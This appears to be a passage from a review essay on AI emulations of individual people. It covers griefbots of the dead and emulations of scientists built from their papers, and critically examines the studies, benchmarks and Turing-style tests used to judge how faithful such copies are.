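Others had tried this before Barbeau. Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Grief tech* (2026) mentions a 2015 chatbot of Roman Mazurenko and the Dadbot that James Vlahos made in 2017. Several companies now sell such services, which differ mainly in whether they play back what the person recorded or generate new replies.

| Service | Material it uses | What the user gets |
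|---|---|---|
| HereAfter | Spoken memories recorded with an automated interviewer, and photographs | The person's own recordings, found by asking questions |
| Almaya | Video memories sorted by theme | The person's own recordings, found through an AI guide |
| Séance AI | Character traits, writing samples, date and cause of death | New replies written by GPT-4 |
| You, Only Virtual | Text messages, social media posts and voice recordings | New replies in text or a cloned voice |
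| Re;memory | Photographs and voice recordings | A talking avatar |
| Afterlife AI | Answers that a living person gives to regular questions | A double for relatives to use after the person's death |

According to WCBI's *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*, Re;memory charges $24 a month for three avatars, and Séance AI charges $19.99 a month for animated pictures that speak in the dead person's voice. In the same article, Jed Brubaker, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, says a single prompt to a free ChatGPT account gives a "reasonable, although thin" likeness. The owner of a Chicago marketing company spent far more, $150,000, on RichieBot, a replica of his father, Richard. According to Reporter.gr, which relays a Wall Street Journal article, 19 people worked on it for six months and gave Claude 17,500 pages of Richard's documents.

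Muldoon explains in *Should AI be allowed to resurrect the dead?* that the company You, Only Virtual works from conversations between the dead person and one living friend or relative, so it copies the person as that friend or relative knew them. Its chief executive, Justin Harrison, argues that an authentic version of the person must keep up with the times and respond to new information. Nobody can check whether such a version changes and responds as the dead person would have.

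### Testing griefbots on living people

Services that play back recordings largely avoid the problem of fidelity, because each answer is something the person said. For the others, one way to study fidelity is to copy a living person. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025), in *Synthetic afterlives*, tried four services with their own data, spending about two days on each. They recorded 20 memories each for HereAfter and Almaya. They gave the two generative services their WhatsApp messages and emails, and also gave You, Only Virtual long voice notes.

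The chatbots imitated people poorly. When one of the researchers described herself to You, Only Virtual as funny, kind, energetic and devoted to her family, the bot kept repeating the description. Its replies were often generic, and it slipped between the first and third person. The intended user of one cloned voice found it "too posh". Séance AI wrote formally when given emails and used short sentences and emojis when given WhatsApp messages, but it couldn't move between the two styles as a person would. It had asked for the cause of death, but it changed the subject when the researchers raised it. Some outputs included invented memories.

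In an interview reported in Newsbomb's *Ερευνήτρια δημιούργησε ψηφιακό αντίγραφο του εαυτού της με AI*, Kidd said that the bots contradicted themselves, lost their train of thought and, like many digital twins, gave a safe, average version of a person. But the evidence comes from a walkthrough by two researchers who were sceptical from the start, knew which words the machine had written, and did not count errors. They used the services in late 2024, so newer models may be more consistent.

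Because Richard had died, RichieBot's makers compared it with other people's memories of him. A psychologist used three instruments, one of them a Big Five personality questionnaire, to compare the bot with a profile based on a detailed survey of 11 people who had been close to him, including cousins, friends and former clients. The bot came across as more outgoing than Richard and lacked his sense of humour. Reporter.gr gives no scores, and the project was partly an advertisement for the son's company, though that makes an unflattering result more believable. Pooling 11 people's memories is also better than relying on one mourner's, because one person's blind spots are less likely to distort the profile.

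### Sixteen people meet their dead

Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, a paper from Brubaker's group published in June, studied 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost a relative or close friend and were willing to talk to a simulation. Each participant briefly described the person's character and way of speaking, then had two chats of about 20 minutes on Zoom, in random order. In one, the bot spoke as the dead person, and in the other, a narrator spoke about them in the third person. Morris and Brubaker (2024) had proposed this distinction in *Generative Ghosts*, calling the first design reincarnation and the second representation.

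A researcher with their camera off pasted each message into GPT-4, checked the reply, edited it lightly and posted it. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds, which limited a chat to about 13 to 20 replies. Interviews followed the chats.

Most participants preferred the first-person version and found it more believable, though several addressed even the narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa". Smithsonian Magazine's *Would you chat with an AI ghost of a deceased loved one?* reports that the bots sometimes invented facts about the dead person without spoiling the experience. Wrong wording disrupted it far more. One man's bot had his stepfather's background right but greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have, and he couldn't get back into the conversation. Another participant's grandmother would have called her "mija", Spanish for "my daughter", but not the other endearments the bot used. The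 participant noticed but carried on. Others objected to "champ" and "sweetie", and one person found the replies too long and dry, more like emails than texts.

A match could also be accidental. One woman thought the narrator was more like her grandmother than the first-person version was, because her grandmother used to talk at her instead of with her. The researchers didn't know this when they designed the narrator.

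### Judging a copy whose original is dead

These reactions are hard to interpret as evidence of fidelity. Dennett could compare DigiDan's answers with his own, but a simulation of a dead person can be checked only against what other people remember. In Manning and colleagues' study, participants judged the simulations against their own memories, knew that every message was simulated and, in most cases, presumably hoped the simulation would work.

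The participants had also supplied the description the bot was based on. Manning told CBS News that the survey asked for positive memories. A bot that portrayed a warm and admirable grandfather would therefore match the description even if the real man had often been difficult. Sawant's checklist favoured his imitations of bloggers for much the same reason.

Users' memories of the dead may also change to match the bot. After her mother died, a Chinese content creator whom Muldoon calls Roro built a public chatbot of her on the platform Xingye. Their relationship had been full of criticism and resentment, and Roro adjusted the bot to be gentler and more attentive than her mother had been. According to Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, *Understanding How Users Use Deadbots to Reconstruct Memories* (2026), a study based on in-depth interviews with users, found that continued conversations tend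 to remove the dead person's bad traits and mix old memories with present events.

A mourner's rejection is therefore better evidence of a chatbot's fidelity than approval is. Someone who hopes for a match and still says "that's not him" has probably noticed a real fault. A mourner who approves could be moved by the words whether or not they sound like the dead person. One participant was struck when the bot asked whether she was taking care of her own heart and not only everyone else's, and wondered where the question had come from, but that question would move many people, whoever they had lost.

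The finding that feeling matters more than facts calls for similar caution. Participants often asked about things they had forgotten or never known, so they couldn't have caught a wrong answer, but they could have noticed a wrong nickname because they knew what their grandmothers had called them.

A blind test is possible, though none of these studies ran one. A builder could hold back some of the dead person's real messages, have the bot answer the same incoming texts, and ask relatives to pick the real reply from each pair. The messages would have to come from conversations the relatives hadn't seen. This would test style and everyday reactions, but not what the person would have thought about events after their death.

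A simpler control would give each mourner two bots, one built from their description of their own grandmother and one from a description of somebody else's. If mourners felt equally close to both, that closeness would depend little on the bot's resemblance to their own grandmother. Bassett (2025), in *Contagious Life*, opens with a claim that AI recreations offer "96.5% similarity" to the original person. Without some such comparison, readers can learn very little from a figure like this.

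### Comfort and harm in mourning

The case for griefbots starts from continuing bonds, the finding that many mourners keep up a relationship with the dead and that this can help them cope. Robert Neimeyer, a therapist at the University of Memphis, sometimes asks patients to imagine talking with the dead person, now "fully healed" of the pain they carried in life. He and Anna Xygkou of the University of Kent worked together on a 2023 study of mourners and chatbots, which interviewed only ten mourners. Scientific American reports that both see similar potential in AI, which Xygkou calls more immersive and interactive. Some of Manning and colleagues' 16 participants described comfort, and one spoke of "the closure I needed so bad". Barbeau's mood improved over the following months, and he partly credited the simulation, but he could not know how he would have felt without it.

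Critics fear that mourners will use a griefbot to avoid accepting the loss. Brubaker himself told the Wall Street Journal that this would be dangerous. Richard's son said that RichieBot reopened the grief of some people who had known his father. Two participants in Manning and colleagues' study worried about becoming too attached themselves, but most such worries were about other people. One woman feared that her brother might question a bot endlessly, because months after a death he was still asking how the person could have done this to him.

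Both sides rely on a handful of interviews and individual cases. No study here randomly assigned mourners to use a griefbot or go without, or measured their grief over several months. Manning and colleagues' sessions were safer than ordinary use, since a facilitator asked about emotional readiness and a researcher read every message before the participant did. By contrast, Barbeau started his first chat alone at three in the morning and continued for ten hours.

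Whether fidelity matters depends on what the mourner wants. Neimeyer's exercise deliberately changes the dead person, and an accurate copy of Roro's mother might have gone on criticising her. But a child who never knew a parent has no memories to check the bot against. Marie Claire interviewed a mother of four who is building a double for her children with Afterlife AI. Her father died when she was six, so she has had to rely on other people's accounts of him, and she doesn't want her children to have to do the same for her. If her double invents a story, they may take it as fact. Manning and colleagues found that people tolerated wrong facts, but those people had known the dead well, so the finding is no reassurance about children who didn't.

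### Consent, disclosure and closing a bot down

Laws against digital replicas often stop applying when a person dies, or cover only people whose identity has commercial value. Marie Claire reports that Australia's Privacy Act 1988 covers only living people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has the same limit, though France has let people leave instructions for handling their personal data after death since 2016. New York (since 2021) and California (since January 2025) restrict some digital replicas of dead performers and other commercially valuable personalities, but neither law was written for people like Pereira. Copyright in her letters or messages might give her heirs some control over those texts, but not over new sentences in her style.

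Relatives can often decide for the dead. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) describes a Harvard panel that included Stacey Wales, whose family made an AI-generated courtroom statement depicting her late brother. In Australia, Erica Cervini considered a bot of her late husband but decided against it because he had never agreed to one. Afterlife AI declines to recreate people who have already died. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, advises people to state in their wills what should happen to their digital information.

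The EU's disclosure rule for chatbots, which has applied since August 2026, also covers griefbots. China's rules for human-like AI services, which its internet regulator proposed partly in response to Xingye, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). Disclosure protects people from deception but probably does little about attachment. Barbeau told the bot that it was a computer simulation, and several of Manning and colleagues' participants spoke to a narrator as if it were their grandparent.

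Shutting down a griefbot can mean a second loss, as Amanda Pereira warned. Project December's bots had limited lifespans and then shut off permanently. Barbeau rationed his conversations so that he would never have to watch the simulation of Jessica Pereira die, and it had a third of its life left when Fagone's story ended. A bot can also shut down because its company fails, and Kidd says that many of these services collapse within a few years. Afterlife AI lets a trusted person stop a double from learning, and releases it to the chosen relatives once someone has verified the death. This process does not determine when the double is shut down. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), the Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska proposed that companies offer a dignified way to retire a bot, limit access to adults, and obtain consent from both the person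 copied and the person who will talk to the copy.

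## Named scientists emulated from their papers

Emulations of scientists are easier to test than griefbots, because a scientist's papers are a dated record of what they chose to study, how they studied it and which methods they criticised. A builder can give a model someone's papers up to a certain year and compare its predictions with the papers that followed, whereas nobody can check a griefbot against what the dead person would have said next.

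Correctly predicting a scientist's next paper can be weak evidence that a model emulates the scientist well. Most scientists stay in one field for years, so a model can often find the next paper by matching topics, especially if the wrong options come from other fields. It may also have read the paper during pretraining. And an answer that convinces outsiders might not convince the scientist.

### MirrorMind's three memories

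*MirrorMind* (2025) describes a system that turns a scientist's publications into a chatbot meant to answer as that scientist. The system stores the publications in three forms, with names mostly borrowed from the psychology of memory.

Episodic memory holds the papers themselves and works by retrieval. The software adds a search for exact words, because a search by meaning can miss an acronym or the name of a technique. It then merges the two ranked lists of passages with a standard formula:

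score = Σ 1 / (k + rank)

The sum runs over the two lists, and k is a constant that stops one very high ranking from dominating. A passage near the top of both lists ranks first.

Semantic memory holds summaries of successive periods in the scientist's career. A language model writes them and is told to look for changes in ideas, focus and method, such as a move from making a model efficient to making it interpretable. The persona schema is a network linking the scientist's main concepts, plus a description of how the scientist typically reasons and writes.

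For each question, the software puts the persona schema in the prompt and finds the period that best fits the question. It uses that period's summary to refine its search for passages, then gives everything to the model. The system uses prompting and retrieval, without fine-tuning. Searching by period might prevent the blending of decades that made DigiDan give Dennett's older view of robots, but MirrorMind's developers report results only for the complete system, so the contribution of each memory is unknown.

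### Picking the next paper out of ten

The developers also built a benchmark, Sci-Twin, from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. They sampled 200 authors at random from many fields, collected 30 to 60 publications for each, and wrote 16 questions per author. In eight, the model judges whether the author has worked on a concept, and the wrong concepts are related to the right ones. In the other eight, it gets the author's recent papers and picks which of ten candidate papers the author wrote next.

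The developers call the next-paper questions "style-based", but a language model rewrote the title and abstract of every candidate paper, so prose style can't help the model being tested. The questions test whether it can predict what the author chose to study.

The table compares MirrorMind with the same model without a memory and with three general-purpose memory systems. Random guessing would find the next paper 10% of the time.

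| Method | Concepts, Qwen3-14B | Concepts, GPT-4o mini | Next paper, Qwen3-14B | Next paper, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 62.4% | 59.4% | 37.4% | 42.1% |
| mem0 | 61.5% | 67.1% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| HippoRAG2 | 69.5% | 66.1% | 41.1% | 47.5% |
| MemoryOS | 69.3% | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| MirrorMind | 72.0% | 68.7% | 49.3% | 52.4% |

MirrorMind scored highest in every column. But in identifying the next paper, the models without a memory were already 27 to 32 points above chance, and MirrorMind added only another 10 to 12. The models without a memory presumably saw the recent papers in the question and picked the candidate on the most similar subject. *MirrorMind* does not explain where the nine wrong papers came from. If many came from other fields, matching topics would be enough to rule them out. The comparison doesn't include a simple program that picks the candidate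 sharing the most words with the recent papers, which would have shown how well matching topics alone works.

The developers kept papers published after a cut-off date out of every system's memory. Those papers may still have been in the two language models' pretraining data, so either model might have recognised one. Most of the 200 authors were probably not famous, so recognition is less likely to explain much of the score.

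A second test used harder wrong answers. The developers took 151 pairs of consecutive papers by 20 researchers, showed the model the title, year and abstract of the earlier paper, and asked which of ten sets of keywords belonged to the later one. The wrong sets came mostly from articles in the same journal or conference, or from works that the earlier paper cited. MirrorMind raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.0% with Qwen3-14B, and from 52.3% to 55.0% with GPT-4o mini. Even the lower scores are far above the 10% expected from guessing, but the gains amount to only six and four more correct answers out of 151, which could easily be chance. If much of MirrorMind's advantage on Sci-Twin came from knowing the author's subfield, we would expect a smaller gain on this test, though the tests differ in other ways too.

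The developers took more care over leakage when they asked the system to predict a paper's co-author. They used 325 papers published in 2025, and every wrong candidate had previously worked with the first author. With ten wrong candidates, MirrorMind was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 24.3% for GPT-4o mini alone. The system could have achieved this large gain by checking which colleague had worked on the paper's subject, without knowing how anyone thinks.

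MirrorMind's developers built emulations of 15 scholars and used them to suggest research ideas. In a blind comparison, researchers preferred MirrorMind's ideas to an ordinary model's 60% of the time. The system was designed to favour ideas that the emulation rated as non-obvious to the scholar, so this result reflects how useful the ideas were rather than how closely the emulations resembled the scholars.

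### Moving a researcher's habits to a new topic

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tried to make topic matching useless. They collected first-author papers by 217 prominent AI researchers. For 100 of the researchers, PhD students copied out the parts of each introduction that gave the background, motivation, approach and solution. GPT-5-nano did this for the other 117, but the main results come from the first 100.

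The team then grouped each researcher's papers by topic and kept the newest topic, typically about two years more recent than the others, for the test. The model read the reasoning from the older papers and had to reason about a problem from the newest topic as the researcher would. Techniques and vocabulary from the older topics would be of little help, so a good emulation would need habits of thought that carry over.

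GPT-5-nano scored each result from 1 to 5 on five scales, judging whether it was consistent with the researcher's record.

| Scale | Example of a habit it looks for |
|---|---|
| Premises | Tracing research problems back to noisy data |
| Strategy | Preferring general theory to practical applications |
| Logic | Turning complex problems into symbols |
| Keywords | Writing "feature manifold" instead of "embedding space" |
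| Taboos | Avoiding an approach that the researcher has criticised, such as fitting data without a theory |

The next table shows the average over the five scales, calculated from the published scores.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No papers | 3.09 | 3.52 | 3.81 | 4.18 |
| Other researchers' papers | 2.88 | 3.36 | 3.63 | 4.10 |
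| The researcher's papers on older topics | 3.12 | 3.56 | 3.81 | 4.22 |
| The researcher's papers on the newest topic | 3.58 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.40 |
| The researcher's real reasoning | 3.71 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.50 |

Gu, Liu and colleagues point out that every model did better with the researcher's own older papers than with somebody else's, and conclude that models can imitate individual behaviour. The results with no papers, in the first row, seem to weaken that conclusion. The researcher's older papers raised the average by at most 0.05 over those results. Most of the gap between the two sets of papers arose because other people's papers made the results worse.

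Taboos were a partial exception. The older papers raised the taboo score by 0.21 for Qwen3 and 0.12 for Llama, more than they raised any other score for those models. Researchers often state in print what they think is wrong with a rival method, so a model can read a taboo directly, but it has to infer a strategy from many papers.

Papers on the newest topic raised scores by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 more than the older ones did, as one would expect if the models relied on subject matter. Good reasoning also seems to score well whether or not it resembles the researcher's. GPT-5.1 with no information about the researcher scored higher than Llama did after reading the researcher's real reasoning.

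The team tried to improve the two smaller models in four ways, with these average scores:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Older papers only | 3.12 | 3.56 |
| Description of the researcher's personality traits | 3.21 | 3.64 |
| Instructions based on theories of cognition | 3.33 | 3.97 |
| Separate fine-tuning for each researcher | 3.16 | 3.55 |
| One model fine-tuned on all researchers, with a profile of each | 2.98 | 2.87 |

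The instructions helped most, though they may have improved the models' reasoning in general without bringing it closer to a particular person's. Fine-tuning one model on all the researchers made its wording most like theirs but did not bring its judgment closer, and it lowered the model's scores on most of the five scales.

Three PhD students also rated 100 outputs from each of the main set-ups. When the models worked from older topics, the raters judged that 2% of GPT-5.1's outputs and none of Qwen3-235B's (a larger relative of the model in the tables) carried over the researcher's way of thinking. With papers on the newest topic, the figures were 4% and 1%. Most of the failures either copied techniques from the earlier papers or tried to reason like the researcher and fell short. The raters agreed only moderately (0.43, where 0 is chance).

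None of the raters was the researcher being emulated, who might have recognised a habit that the students missed or rejected one they had accepted. The models may also have read the test papers in pretraining, since the researchers are well known, and the main results don't separate papers published after each model's training. If the models did remember the papers, it helped them very little. A deeper problem is that researchers write introductions after the work is done, and Gu, Liu and their coauthors acknowledge that colleagues, revision and the conventions of a field shape the result. An emulation could match an introduction perfectly without reproducing how the researcher arrived at the idea.

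### Researchers correct their own profiles

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) had researchers judge what a model inferred about them. Their tool, MyScholarQA, writes reports on the scientific literature for a particular reader but doesn't answer as that reader, so it isn't an emulation. Like MirrorMind, though, it starts by reading papers and inferring what a person knows, how they do research and write, whom they write for and what they believe.

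Twenty-one computer science researchers each brought five papers and three questions. In 90-minute interviews, they corrected their profiles, chose among the tool's suggestions for adapting each report, and rated the reports. They were satisfied with 73% of what they saw. Some were impressed by how much the tool had noticed, and one said it had detected things they "didn't think it can detect".

The team sorted the complaints into recurring errors. For profiles, the commonest were:

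| Error | Share of complaints about profiles |
|---|---|
| Terms or details that don't fit the person's area | 27.6% |
| A claim about the whole person that is true of only some papers | 17.9% |
| A convention of the field presented as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| A contrast that misdescribes the person ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |

The third error is describing a researcher in terms that don't distinguish them from their colleagues. The study's example is "You enumerate contributions", which is true of many computer scientists. An outside judge comparing this statement with the papers would mark it correct, and only someone who knows how the researcher differs from their colleagues would object. Some of the other errors may arise because participants could bring papers they admired or needed for a project, as well as their own.

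Most complaints about the suggestions were that they were too narrow (43.8%) or strayed from the question (23.6%). The most common complaint about the reports was vagueness (38.0%).

Before the interviews, the team had tested the tool in the usual way, with simulated users and a language model as judge. The judge chose the personalised suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time, but five real users in a pilot liked the two kinds about equally. The team later gave four language models the same material that the interviewed users had seen and asked them to predict whether each user was satisfied. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. Predicting satisfaction with a research tool is different from judging resemblance to a researcher, but the result is a reason to distrust GPT-5-nano's scores in the study of 217 researchers.

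### TIGER learns one person's taste from ratings

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected ratings of research ideas rather than inferring a researcher's taste from papers. They took 400 requests that people had submitted to Hypogenic AI, a service for generating research ideas, and had five models each propose an idea for every request. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2. Three language models also rated them, and the study treated each model as a "researcher" with its own preferences.

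For each rater, the team trained a reward model, which predicts how that rater would score an idea. They then had Qwen3-8B, a small model, generate new ideas and adjusted its weights so that it produced ideas with a higher reward:

reward = predicted rating − penalties for poor quality, bad format and excessive length

Before the reward model scored an idea, another model rewrote it in plain language so that the generator couldn't earn a higher score with exciting phrases.

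The team tested the reward models on 80 requests held out of training. The score is how often a model ranked two ideas for the same request in the same order as the rater.

| Ratings to predict | Model trained on PhD researcher 1 | Model trained on PhD researcher 2 | Models trained on language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

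This test is better than the others in three ways. Both ideas in a pair answer the same request, so topic matching can't easily explain the scores. There was no published paper to remember, and the ratings came from the researchers themselves. But a model trained on one PhD researcher predicted the other's ratings almost as well as their own model did, so most of what the models learned was taste that the two people shared. The personal part added 1.9 percentage points for the first researcher and 5.3 for the second, and even these figures are probably a little too high, because the team used the same 80 requests to choose the best version of each model.

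The two researchers then compared ideas from their own generators with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. One preferred the personalised idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17. Random choices would produce 19 or more about 10% of the time, and 17 or more about 29% of the time. Neither researcher compared ideas from their own generator with ideas from the other's, so even a clear preference could have come from better ideas in general rather than personalisation.

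The team did make that comparison for the language-model raters. Each rater preferred ideas from the generator trained for it, and generators trained for other raters won between 3% and 37% of the comparisons. The team also removed parts of the system for one of these raters, GPT-5.6 Terra. It preferred the complete system to a version without the taste model 67% of the time, and to a version without the general quality checks 91% of the time.

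### What whole research communities did next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write proposals without imitating anyone in particular. They compared these proposals with papers that people in those areas published from January to August 2026. The areas were machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals.

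Another model wrote a short summary of each paper and proposal, covering its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. A judge model then decided which parts of two summaries matched. The benchmark's human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another. On average, the proposals scored 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas.

The next table shows the share of 2026 papers on machine learning systems that had a match, for agents that each received a research topic.

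| Part of the idea | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the right problems far more easily than the right approaches. Scores for approaches are low partly because approaches are so specific that even the human papers rarely share one. Relative to the human level, both DeepSeek and Llama did worse on plans than on problems in this area. But across all four areas, the team puts Llama at roughly a third of the human level on every part, so the conclusion is better supported for DeepSeek.

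One example concerns language models that keep much of their network in separate "experts" and load only those they need. Loading them is slow. The 2026 paper retrained the component that chooses experts so that it favoured recently used ones. An AI proposal instead predicted which experts a prompt would need and loaded them early. Another proposal from the same AI did match the human approach.

Leakage doesn't seem to have inflated the results. Two of the six models were trained before 2026 and couldn't have seen the papers, yet they reached 26% of the human level on ideas, compared with 14% for the four newer models. The small number of proposals doesn't explain most of the gap either. Most comparisons used 300 proposals against as many as 5,188 papers, but sets up to 17 times larger still levelled off far below the human level.

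A mismatch with the community could mean that the AI had found something better. To test this, eleven experienced reviewers rated 192 papers and proposals from 0 to 100 without knowing which were which. Proposals scored 58 for presentation, close to the papers' 63, but only 50 for expected success, compared with 71 for the papers. Proposals with no human counterpart scored lowest on expected success. Published work has an advantage on that measure because researchers usually publish approaches that worked. Matching human ideas was not a sign of quality either, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most and received the lowest ratings. Vague proposals may be easier to match.

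These results concern communities, and a single scientist could be easier or harder to predict. But they suggest a better version of the next-paper test. If MirrorMind's ten candidates differed mainly in subject, the test measured what models do best. Choosing among ten papers that tackle the same problem in different ways would test whether a model knows how that scientist would approach it.

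## What the different tests can and cannot show

Much of MirrorMind's next-paper score could have come from matching topics, and most of the other good scores so far also have a possible explanation other than faithful emulation. The table lists what a good result on each kind of test shows and what could produce it without faithful emulation.

| Test | What a good result establishes | What else could produce it |
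|---|---|---|
| Experts try to pick the real answer from a set | Experts can't reliably find the person's answer | Short answers, an untypical real answer, or so many machine answers that one gets lucky |
| Ratings of resemblance | The answers fit the raters' idea of the person | Fluent prose, or raters who know only the person's reputation |
| Agreement on held-out survey answers | The emulation predicts answers to questions like those in the person's record | Most people giving the same answer, or overlapping questions |
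| Correlation across people | The emulations put people in roughly the right order | Demographic facts that already separate people |
| Choices with real stakes | The emulation predicts what the person does when it costs something | Most people choosing alike |
| Recorded votes | The emulation predicts public decisions | Party loyalty, or a model that remembers the vote |
| Next-paper prediction | The emulation knows what the person works on | Topic matching, or a model that has read the paper |
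| Judgment by friends or by the person copied | Those who know the person best accept the emulation | Hope that it works, or an exchange too short to expose it |

When a test compares the emulation with a recorded answer, any information that predicts the answer raises the score, including the person's party or field. A baseline can show when this happens, and correlations need one as much as accuracy does. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between demographic simulations and the participants on five personality traits, although the simulations' average error was no better than giving everyone the sample's average. This can happen if the correlation is calculated across each person's traits instead of across people.

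When a test uses judges, the result depends on how well they know the person. In the Dennett study, Schwitzgebel and colleagues had experts and paid participants rate the same answers from 1 to 5. One machine answer, which described consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe", averaged 1.20 from the experts and 3.59 from the paid participants. The experts rated how much it sounded like Dennett, while the paid participants rated how much it sounded like any real philosopher, so both groups could be right.

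### Two results on a clearer scale

Experts on Dennett picked his answer 51% of the time from a set of five. Some of those picks were lucky guesses, and a simple model can remove them. Suppose an expert recognises Dennett's answer on a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With n answers to choose from,

score = k + (1 − k) / n

so k = (0.51 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 39%. The same calculation gives 35% for the blog readers and 5% for the paid participants. The 80% that the researchers had predicted for the experts would have meant recognising Dennett 75% of the time.

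Under the model, an expert who doesn't recognise the answer is equally likely to pick any of the five. But nine of the 40 machine answers, about one per question, got no votes from the experts. If experts could always rule out one machine answer, random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time and k would fall to 35%. Some experts who chose wrongly were probably not guessing. On the question about robots with beliefs, 20 of the 25 chose a machine answer, many for good reasons. If more of the wrong picks were confident mistakes, fewer of the right picks were lucky guesses, and k is closer to 51%.

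The calculation also counts every kind of recognition. Dennett's use of "Dave" and "Jerry" gave him away on two questions, which 80% and 76% of the experts got right. On the other eight questions, the experts picked his answer 44% of the time, so k was about 30%.

For the General Social Survey, a useful accuracy scale has at its low end the score from predicting the most common answer for everyone, and at its high end how consistently participants repeat their own answers two weeks later.

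| Method | Exact matches | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic simulation | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Same records, model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 79% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

On this scale, the demographic simulation covers almost none of the distance and the combined simulation covers two-thirds of it. Their normalised accuracies, 0.76 and 0.92, make them look much more alike.

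Scores on this scale depend on where it starts and ends. It starts at the participants' own most common answers, which a company simulating a new group wouldn't know. Park and colleagues also tried the most common answers from the public 2022 survey, which matched 56.3% of the participants' answers on the 132 questions that the surveys shared. If the scale started there, the demographic simulation would cover about 18% of the distance and the combined simulation 71%, though the two sets of questions differ slightly. Participants who remembered their earlier answers would have raised the top of the scale. The scale also counts every percentage point equally, but the last few are probably the hardest to gain.

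### Conversations with people who know the target

Most of these tests score single answers. A conversation also shows how someone reacts to a joke, an objection or a change of subject. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or an emulation of that person, then decided which it was. The study emulated 12 people, and each model could draw on memories built from the person's old messages.

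| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| o1, prompted | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the person's messages | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The last row shows that judges rejected the real person 29% of the time, so the best emulation's 44% is closer to success than it looks. The gap between an emulation and the real person measures how well judges could tell them apart. It was 26 points for the best emulation and 65 for GPT-4o. But the judges were looking for a machine, and they could spot the prompted models because their answers were too polished and enthusiastic. These failures therefore don't show that the models had the wrong opinions.

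Using a human impostor makes it harder for the judge to win by spotting the machine. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had a judge chat for up to ten minutes with two hidden partners, a friend and someone imitating that friend. They first ran 30 rounds with groups of three friends and no machine. To prevent trivia questions, the judge and both partners had to plan a response to an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant stranded on the roof of a skyscraper.

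The judges found the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%. Guessing would produce a result at least that far from half more often than not. Friends could hardly recognise one another in this format, so the test is easy for a machine to pass.

The researchers then emulated one of themselves. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro his personality scores, a 2,400-word autobiography and excerpts retrieved from an archive of 434,085 messages. The judges were 20 of his friends, who didn't know a machine was involved. They took the emulation for him in seven of ten rounds against a friend imitating him, and in seven of 20 against the man himself. The researchers stress that neither result is distinguishable from guessing. He was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself.

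The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Several noticed that the emulation overused the real man's emojis and greetings, just as DigiDan overused Dennett's phrases. One friend insulted the emulation's competence and got no reaction, whereas the real man "would've pushed back". A test of single answers would never show that fault.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, tested single replies with two groups of judges, friends and strangers. They used five methods to make a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, imitate one volunteer from ten years of private messages. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply and the five imitations by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile. The friends put the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers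 preferred one of the imitations to the real reply, by a margin far too large to be chance.

Guo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone matters, while retrieving old messages helped most with questions about opinions. A single overall score would not show this difference.

Neither these studies nor the Dennett study had an expert question an emulation at length about the person's own subject. An expert could ask for the reasons behind a view, object to them, and see whether the emulation concedes the points the person would. This would come closer to testing judgment than any test described so far. But each long conversation yields only one verdict, and the real person has to take part in as many conversations as the machine. The expert may also identify the machine by using tricks that expose any chatbot, which again reveals little about whether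 the emulation got the person's views right.

### Benchmarks and model judges

Conversation tests are slow to run, so developers mostly rely on benchmarks that a computer can score. A benchmark by Du and colleagues has 2,000 items from Chinese microblogs, 2,500 from the messaging service Telegram and 1,187 from eight out-of-copyright novels. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right reply 90% of the time for characters in the novels and 54% of the time for microblog users. The novels were very probably in models' training data, which may explain part of the difference.

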